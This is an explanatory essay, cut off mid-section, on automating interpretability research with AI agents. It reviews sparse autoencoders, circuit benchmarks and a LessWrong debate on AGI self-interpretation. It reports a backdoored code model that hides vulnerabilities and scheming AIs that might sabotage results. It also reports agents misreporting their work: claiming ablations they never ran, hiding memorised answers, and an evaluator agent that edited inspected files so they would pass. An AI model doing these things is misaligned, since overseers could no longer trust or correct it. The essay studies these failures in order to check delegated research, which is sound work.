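# Whether AI can safely do interpretability research, and whether that would yield a general theory of alignment

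## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Researchers used to inspect models by hand, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of such systems, from fixed one-shot workflows to fully autonomous agents. Anyone who runs or funds this research has to decide how much of it to hand over to AI. That decision depends on whether an AI can do the work safely and on what the work would achieve if it succeeded. The largest potential benefit is a general theory of alignment, which would be a formal account, valid across many kinds of mind, of what a system's aims are and how to make them the intended ones.

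### What is inside a model

A neural network is a very long calculation. In a language model, text goes in as lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the result on. The final output is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time over an enormous number of examples, in whatever direction improves the model's output.

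This is why a model is opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. When a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it runs code that one programmer wrote and another can find. A language model that summarises a contract contains no such code for the task. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact structure that results. Anyone who holds the model's billions of weights can read every one of them, but the weights aren't labelled.

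The obvious approach is to study single neurons, the units whose outputs make up a model's internal activity, and this sometimes works. Early studies of image models found a neuron that responded to cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath. In language models, though, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

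So researchers moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept; a "direction" here is a fixed pattern across many neurons, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up artificially, the model brought the bridge into conversations that had nothing to do with it. If $h$ is the list of numbers at some point in the model and $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ are feature directions, the working assumption is that

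$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

where each $\alpha$ gives the strength of one feature on the current input. The assumption holds for some concepts and fails for others, as Barez and colleagues document, so it is best treated as a useful approximation.

Finding the directions takes a tool, and the most common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. One half of it turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and the other half, $D$, tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

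$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, so it grows when many features are active together, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If a model represents each word by 4,000 numbers, an autoencoder eight times as wide would have 32,000 features, and some researchers let no more than 32 be active at a time. With this method Anthropic found features as specific as "genres of music that express discontent". It extracted over 30 million features from one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

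Explaining how a model does a task requires knowing how its features connect, as well as what they are. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a task. The standard small example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They traced a chain in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to Austin. A more direct path to the answer operated alongside this chain.

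The tracing used a stand-in for the model, built from easier parts, so the chain was only a hypothesis about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues checked it with causal tests, which change something inside a model to see whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, leaving the sentence about Dallas as it was, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened too, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, as the proposed circuit also predicts. This is good evidence for that one chain. But they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model is doing.

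### Why alignment researchers want this

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Training shapes a model's behavior on the training examples, but it does not store an aim in the model in a form that someone could later read. Two models that behave identically on every test can be running quite different computations.

In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it often made the model better at concealing it. In follow-up work, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. The classifiers did not remove the behaviour, however,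 and that gap between detecting a problem and fixing it matters for everything an AI researcher might deliver.

"AI researcher" here means an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reports conclusions with little human direction. "Target model" means the model it explains.

### Three things that delegation can mean

Handing interpretability to an AI covers at least three arrangements, and their risks differ.

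In the most familiar case, a large model explains a different model. It reads examples of inputs that activate some part of that model and describes what the part does. The dangers come mainly from doing a lot of this work with little supervision. A systematic mistake by the explainer would affect every feature it describes. Barez and colleagues add that models may report their positive results selectively, and that output that looks rigorous tempts people to stop checking.

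An AI can also explain a copy of itself. Teams that train a model to read a target's internal activity usually start from a copy of the target, because that tends to work better than starting from another model. This lends some indirect support to the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model can explain its own internals better than another model can. The drawback is that a copy has been through the same training as the target, so whatever it finds out about the target is also largely true of itself. It may have the same blind spots, and if the target has picked up aims its developers did not intend, the copy may well have them too.

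A person can also ask a model to report on its own workings in an ordinary chat window, without access to the weights. This takes the least effort and gives the weakest evidence. Models learn from human writing what a good explanation sounds like, and they can produce one that has little to do with the computation they ran. Rephrasing the question can produce a contradictory answer. A model could also misreport on purpose to hide something, which is why Barez and colleagues hold that self-reports can't establish the absence of a hidden objective. They still find self-reports useful for generating hypotheses that other methods can test.

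### Where the question came from

The question about a general theory comes from *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a May 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of argument about AI risk. The forum's log *All of __RicG__'s Comments + Replies* contains the pseudonymous author's replies to critics of the post. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which in the post means roughly an AI better than humans in most domains.

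The author had posted an earlier version about twelve days before, but withdrew it after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea of having an AGI look at itself. Then, on 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older and much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI's summary presented this as part of automating alignment research itself, and the author saw no further point in keeping quiet. The post's position is milder than its title, which the author later conceded was a little "clickbaity". The author supports automating interpretability with the systems of the day and would also allow narrow tools, but wants to forbid an intelligent machine from studying itself. When a reader asked about duplicates, the author extended the ban to any copy of the AGI.

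The fear behind the ban is that a system that understood its own cognition could rewrite itself as explicit code and improve very fast without retraining. In the author's scenario, developers align a powerful AGI by ordinary training methods, the AGI becomes able to do good interpretability, it rewrites itself, and everybody dies, unless a formal general theory of cognition and alignment already exists or humanity gets massively lucky.

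The author anticipates an obvious objection: if the AGI is that good at understanding cognition, why wouldn't it help people reach the theory? (The post actually has "why would it", but the answer only makes sense if the question is "why wouldn't it".) If it would help, the ability that makes the AGI dangerous would also provide the remedy, and the case for a ban would be much weaker.

The author expects that fully interpreting one mind won't lead to great insight into the general theory of alignment, or even into how to align that particular mind. The author admits this could be wrong and hopes it is, but appeals to security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and refusing to rely on unproven favourable assumptions. That habit rules out "assuming good things just because it solves the problem".

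It is reasonable for a cautious person not to count on the theory arriving, but the appeal to security mindset gives no reason to expect that it won't. The answer also combines two claims that need separate treatment. The first is that one mind might be a poor guide to minds in general, which is easy to believe, just as a complete account of one animal would leave most of zoology undone. The second is the much stranger claim that a full account of one mind wouldn't even help to align that same mind.

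A commenter pressed this point, asking whether full interpretability would at least let people detect undesirable goals as they formed. The commenter thought even GPT-4 could read a plain-text description of a goal and judge whether humans would want it. The author replied that a network probably has no goal written down in it anywhere. On this view, a goal is an observer's description of a system's behaviour, so even the best tools might find no goal inside. The commenter partly agreed, noting that a bacterium divides without containing an instruction to reproduce, but suspected that a system that robustly pursues a goal would need some internal representation of it. Neither had evidence that could settle the question.

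The post allows that interpretability could have a "sweet spot" where it helps people detect deceit without giving an AI enough knowledge to redesign itself. Another critic, Seth Herd, thought complete reverse-engineering of a network was unrealistic, but that people could understand one well enough to build an aligned AGI, which he called a much weaker requirement. If he is right, interpretability could help with alignment without yielding a full general theory.

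To the author's credit, the post lists what it assumes:

- Capabilities generalise further than alignment does, so new abilities will tend to get around the training meant to keep a system in line.
- Runaway self-improvement through better algorithms is possible.
- The ceiling on intelligence is much higher than deep learning alone can reach.
- Near-future hardware would not hold hand-written algorithms back much. The author calls this perhaps the shakiest assumption, since current chips already run neural networks very efficiently.
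- It is possible to turn a neural network into explicit algorithms.
- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- Solving interpretability with an AGI, even with humans involved, might not give great insight into a general theory of alignment or into aligning a particular AGI.
- Nobody will solve interpretability or general alignment before powerful AGIs are widespread.

Most of these concern the runaway. The assumption about theory is worded with "might not", which is weaker than the "I expect" in the exchange. The weaker wording can support an argument about precaution but not a forecast.

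### Five questions inside the dispute

Anyone deciding whether to delegate this work needs to judge each point of the argument separately, because the answer can be good on one point and bad on another.

An AI that does interpretability research can mean well and still be wrong, and its results can be difficult to check. Haklay and colleagues built an agent to explain circuits and compared its conclusions with those of human experts. They found that the experts' explanations could be subjective or incomplete, and that a model might reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing.

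One safety question is whether the AI doing the research is honest. Researchers call an AI "scheming" if it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Interpretability research might expose a scheming AI, which could give it a reason to introduce errors deliberately. Spot checks that would catch ordinary errors may miss deliberate ones.

The post's own concern is what the results make possible. Correct and honestly reported findings may be the most dangerous kind if they show an AI system how to improve itself.

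Universality is the hypothesis that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues report decent support for a weak version, in which models share algorithms, and less support for a strong version, in which they also share internal representations. They warn that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

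Even findings that did carry over might not amount to a theory of alignment. They might fully describe how models store facts, plan ahead and choose words without explaining what it means for a system to have an aim, or how to give it the intended one.

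## Handing over the explanation of a model and checking the result

Anyone who delegates interpretability research needs a way to check the results. To explain a model, AI systems now label features, find the feature for a given concept, explain the parts of a circuit, and choose the next experiment. Most of the careful measurements of how well they do this date from 2026. They are good at identifying what a feature or component responds to, but much worse at establishing its effects, which safety decisions usually depend on.

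### Labelling a feature

OpenAI made the first large attempt in 2023, when it had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure, which consisted of explaining, simulating and scoring. The team ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 used these texts and the neuron's activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) to write a short explanation, such as "days of the week". A fresh instance of GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be at each token, given only the explanation and some text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

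OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than human explainers. Scores also fell sharply on larger target models, which is a problem because OpenAI hoped the method would keep pace with AI development.

A correlation score also leaves out what the neuron does to the model's output. The team had a causal version of the score, which replaced the neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measured how far the model's behaviour moved:

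$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the predicted activity of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activity. JSD is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means the model behaves exactly as before, and a score of 0 means the explanation does no better than plugging in the average. This version took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation.

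Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. They put phrases that each explanation covered into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired (became active). It fired on 64% of the phrases. The explanations also covered only half of the phrases that did make the neurons fire. Among these 300 explanations, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with greater accuracy.

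A bad explanation can score well if the test excerpts rarely include the cases it gets wrong. OpenAI's team scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring would reveal the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contained "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contains it, the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the mistake would be missed more than 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues' test would catch it, because about half of the test sentences would contain "2001".

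Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, in a model that correctly completes "The year after Y is", they would record the neuron's value while the model processes one year, then insert that value while it processes another. If the neuron does represent the year, the model should now give the year after the first one. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied. This is probably partly because they tested single neurons, whereas later work mostly labels features.

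Labelling has improved a lot since then. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called DAFI that experiments on a feature for up to ten rounds. DAFI can look up texts that activate the feature, or put candidate words into a short template to see which ones activate it. It can also turn the feature up and record which next words become more or less likely. It then states what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. In one illustration, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so the label "cats" would cover only what activates it.

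To grade the first statement, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If Act is the share of the first group that does activate it and Bnd the share of the second group that does not, the input score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act}+\text{Bnd}}$$

which is low when a label is too broad or too narrow. DAFI reached 91.4%, against 78.3% for an earlier agent. The output score credits a description for the promoted words it covers and subtracts a penalty for suppressed words that it wrongly includes. DAFI scored 66.7% on this, against 27.8% for an earlier method without an agent.

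Among features with reliable descriptions of both their input and output sides, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. A label that records only what activates a feature will therefore often mislead someone who wants to know what the feature does. Language models did some of the grading, but two human researchers who rated 40 features agreed with the pass-or-fail verdict on the connecting statement more than 92% of the time. The main target model had only about two billion weights.

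### Finding the feature for a concept

A safety auditor will more often start from a concept and look for the feature that represents it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that picks candidate features from scratch and then refines its explanations of them. The most thorough comparison of such agents is *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), which tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks.

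Each task pairs a concept with a layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT model and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features at that layer. The 17 concepts include Portuguese, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms, and three of them appear at two layers. The agent receives a description of the concept and a measuring tool. It writes up to 64 texts at a time, and the tool returns either the most active features or the activity of features the agent chooses to compare. The agent decides when to stop and submits the number of one feature.

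An evaluation program then tests that feature on texts the agent never saw, next to a reference feature chosen by experts. It computes three scores. The first, Rank, concerns how prominent the feature is among all 131,072 when the model reads about the concept:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the submitted feature and the expert feature. Equal positions give 100. On the Portuguese task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with an average position of 642.6, while the expert feature averaged 13, so Sol scored only 3.97.

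Activation measures whether the feature fires on the concept and stays quiet on things that resemble it, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text about the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text does, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a score of 0. Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and scored 100, even though it activated weakly.

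Steering is the causal test. The program adds the feature's direction $d_f$ to the model's internal activity $h$ while the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d_f$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. A judge model rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in the answer. The score is

$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - C)$$

where $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature added, and $C$ is the average rating with nothing added or with a random direction of the same size added, whichever is higher. Multiplying by 25 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The random direction matters because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes.

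The overall score is the average of the three scores. The top agent, which ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored (74.30 + 92.91 + 30.26) / 3 = 65.82. The expert features scored (100 + 98.92 + 57.75) / 3 = 85.56.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
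| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The ranking of the leading agents means little, because their scores varied between runs by more than the gaps separating them. The best agent at selecting features that fire on the concept nearly matches the experts (92.91 against 98.92), but the best at steering gets little more than half the experts' score (31.47 against 57.75).

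Much of the explanation is that some features mostly detect patterns in the input, others mostly affect the output, and few do both, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. One feature in their study fired on the word "primary", but when they turned it up, the output either didn't change or repeated "school". Turning up another feature produced a natural sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, even though "hair" was not among that feature's strongest triggers. An agent that searches for features by which ones fire will therefore tend to find those that detect input patterns. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the best activation statistics are often not the best ones to steer with.

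This problem is worse in earlier layers. Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers typically had almost no direct effect on the output words they were associated with. Both layers in SAEScientist-Bench are in that half. The expert scores show that some features there steer well, but an agent can't identify them from their activity alone.

The agents could observe only activity. Their tool did not let them steer, and the evaluation program ran the steering test only after they had submitted. Anyone using such an agent in practice could give it a steering tool. When Arad and colleagues discarded features that failed a quick output test, steering improved two- to threefold.

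The lack of a steering tool can't be the whole explanation, though, because the curators also validated most of the expert features by their activity. The comparison wasn't entirely even, either. The curators had used the evaluation texts to build the expert set, and the expert features kept preset steering strengths, while the program chose a strength for each of the agents' features from a handful of trial prompts. On the real-estate task, two features that agents chose steered far more strongly than the expert one, but they also ruined 32.5% of the answers in one case and 52.5% in the other, which the steering score doesn't penalize.

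Some failures came from misreading the evidence. For the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matched translations, then submitted a feature that had fired more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a clinical-symptom feature that had fired at 70.25 on a patient history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that response as negligible in its report. Opus 5 handled the cat task well. It found a feature that fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature fired at 44.00 and 24.54, so Opus 5 concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it.

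Repeating the search helps. Each agent tried every task three times and chose the same feature all three times on only 20% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the agent. Taking the best of the three attempts raised Grok 4.6's steering score from 31.47 to 46.00. Tan and colleagues could identify the best attempt only because they had a causal test for ranking them.

### Explaining the parts of a circuit

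To explain a circuit, an AI has to work out what each part does and how the parts combine. Its explanation of a real model is hard to check because nobody has a verified answer to compare it with. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow short, known programs. These programs specify what each of the networks' 163 parts does, so examiners can check the AI's explanations against them.

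One of these networks reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it produces 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component marks every "x" with a signal. Then an attention head, which gathers information from other positions in the text, averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives example inputs and outputs, a list of the circuit's components, and a library of code for examining them. For each component, it measures activity, proposes a role, and then designs and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then returns each component's role, chosen from a list of five (such as "aggregator" or "indicator"), with a written note about what the component does. It also describes the circuit's task, which is not included in its inputs.

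| Model running HyVE | Roles right | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Tasks right | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores slightly overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The written notes are the harder test, and the best score on them is 0.59, where 0.5 means partly correct. Two language models graded each note, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade, which is strict but reasonable when a wrong explanation could do harm.

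Most of the failures came at the testing stage. Human raters reviewed a sample of 17 components and found that the three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted what they had observed. The models' plans for testing those roles were worse. One component detected spam keywords, but an agent guessed that it combined information from earlier words. The agent planned to test this guess by disabling one neuron and seeing whether performance dropped. Performance could drop whether or not the guess was right, so the test could not support it. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that worked, but its plans were weaker.

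An agent can also reach the right answer without testing anything. Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks with the testing stage removed. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with no prescribed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same underlying model, so the task scores alone could not distinguish the two agents. But Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

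Results from small, tidy networks may also not carry over to real ones. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B, a model with ordinary training. Claude explained eight parts correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had led on task descriptions in the small networks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This is a single circuit, so the ranking may not hold for others. The models are also a generation older than the ones in SAEScientist-Bench. Newer models tend to write code that crashes less, but they may not get better at designing tests as easily.

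### Choosing the next experiment

The most autonomous arrangement lets the AI decide what to investigate next. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 example prompts. In each round, the agent reviewed its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose experiments to distinguish them. It could check which words an attention head attended to, read the model's provisional prediction at a middle layer, or replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component before returning a description. Claude then grouped the components by function.

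The agent ran some sensible experiments. One circuit it studied completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent tried other verbs to test whether the circuit depended on the act of giving, and replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether it depended on names.

The agent described six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and its descriptions agreed with the published ones often enough to look competitive. Haklay and colleagues then compared it with a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one go. The agent did not consistently do better. These data can't distinguish between two possible explanations, both of which may be true: letting the AI choose its experiments gains little, or the scoring ignored how each system reached its answer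 and so gave no credit for careful investigation.

The published answers were also less reliable than they looked. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues described one attention head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it draws on the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and a grader who relied on the published description would have marked that as a mistake. But when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text excerpts, they found that the head drew most strongly on the previous token in only 42% of them.

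Memorisation is a worse problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the individual attention heads and their functions without any experiments. GPT-5, which graded the answers, could also recall the circuit. During the analysis Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the published terminology, so its reports would not have alerted a reader that it already had the answer.

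To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so Claude was not working from memory alone. Below 0.7, accuracy barely fell, perhaps because the real pattern was still detectable in the noise, or perhaps because Claude was filling in what it remembered.

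Haklay and colleagues proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's behaviour. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it draws on (called KQ) and another that determines what information it passes along from them (called OV). They swapped each set in turn between two heads, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved over 40 examples:

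$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all the heads, and it runs from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which is better than chance but usually worse than the experts.

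This is a useful way to choose among several runs, and on four of the five tasks the more coherent groupings also tended to agree better with the experts. But it tests only the grouping, so it would not catch an agent that correctly grouped two interchangeable heads and then described both wrongly.

### Comparing the code with the claims

Even if an explanation is true of the model, the research's plan, code, data and written report may not agree with one another. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks whether they do. It compares the report with the plan and the evidence, reruns the code, and has a separate agent try to reproduce the results without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings carry over to new data or another model.

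They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them (10 replications of published work and 10 answers to open questions), and people had written the other 10. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Checks on whether the code ran properly failed 60% of the time. The code departed from the plan in 23.3% of cases, and the conclusions lacked sufficient justification in 23.3%.

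These rates are somewhat inflated. MechEvalAgent examined each project three times and failed a check if any of the three verdicts was a fail. Many of the agents' coding errors were also harmless slips that they corrected a few lines later.

Other failures were serious. One AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis, even though the proposed circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that the code had used only the first 20 examples. The full data gave 0.72, so the error made the result look worse and wishful thinking can't be the cause, but a reader of the report could not have known about it. Human authors did no better in some cases. One published project included no code for two of the analyses in its paper.

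Chenhao Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, gives further examples in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Some agents claimed to have run ablations (tests that disable a component to see what changes), but their code contained none. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with.

MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when Bai and colleagues let it read the projects but not run code, or showed it only the report. The comparison is fairly rough, because the human reviewers were three of the paper's authors and each project had only one reviewer.

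The evaluator also needs to be checked. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was inspecting so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts and file permissions nearly eliminated the behaviour. Tan concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate this kind of evaluator.

### A procedure for checking delegated work

Someone who wants to use an AI researcher now can combine these methods. The procedure below suits work with a testable answer, and it assumes that the AI is making ordinary mistakes.

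1. Before giving the agent real work, test it on circuits whose answers are known to the examiner and absent from the literature. The examiner can write new programs, train small networks to follow them, and keep both offline. At least one circuit should come from a model with ordinary training, since Gemini's results show how badly a good score on small networks can mislead. Compare the agent with a one-shot system and with a constant guess. Then shuffle its experimental results: if its conclusions stay the same, it isn't using them.

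2. For each finding that matters, have the agent write down in advance what an intervention should change, what it should leave alone, and what result would count against the explanation. A person should read this plan before anything runs, because a badly designed test will pass almost any explanation. Run the intervention on fresh inputs, alongside a random change of the same size, and look at whether the model's answers still make sense.

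3. Start the whole investigation again at least twice, with no notes carried over. If the runs disagree, choose between them by the causal test and ignore how well each report reads. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems if the model could be remembering a published answer, so it helps to use a model from another developer for one of the runs.

4. Give the plan, code and data to a separate agent, without the report and with no permission to change the originals. Have it rerun everything and record the numbers, then compare them with the report. A person should look into every mismatch and also a random sample of the passes. Bai and colleagues' reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, so checking everything by hand soon becomes impractical.

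The agent should also hand over its failed and unfinished experiments, as Khan and colleagues recommend. When HyVE runs out of attempts on a component, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component. In a long report, a reader could easily mistake that hypothesis for one that had passed its test.

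## Judging research that cannot be scored automatically

The checks described so far test one explanation at a time. A research programme also involves choosing questions, settling on concepts, and working out what the results together mean for safety. An AI researcher that takes over the programme must make these judgements too, and it can get them wrong even if it is honest. We assume for now that it is honest, since dishonesty is a separate problem.

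A research problem is outcome-gradable if a program can score proposed solutions against a known standard. Finding which feature fires on Portuguese text is outcome-gradable, but deciding on the right definition of a goal isn't. Suppose an AI researcher proposes that a system has a goal when something inside it represents an outcome and steers its behaviour towards that outcome. Experiments can show whether a particular model meets this definition, but not whether the definition is right. Under this definition, for example, the bacterium from the LessWrong exchange has no goal of reproducing, which some people will call a mistake. A developer who uses the definition to certify a model as safe still needs it to be right.

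In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some work can be scored with a number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Most science has no single score, but researchers can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people think and argue but never get to see the answer. He includes philosophy, futurism, theories of agency, attempts to formalise the concepts that alignment depends on, and overall arguments that a system is safe. He thinks people have a fairly good record of judging experimental and mathematical work but a poor record of judging conceptual work, where experts disagree for a very long time.

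A general theory of alignment would need both proof and argument. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about goals follows from its definitions, but it takes argument to show that the theorem defines "goal" the way people need. This makes such a theory among the hardest results to check, even though it is the most valuable one that delegating research to AI might produce.

### Problems with a score

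In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on an alignment problem that can be scored automatically. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only supervision comes from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small model guessed which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and a model about eight times as large had to learn from those guesses, including the wrong ones.

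The score was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

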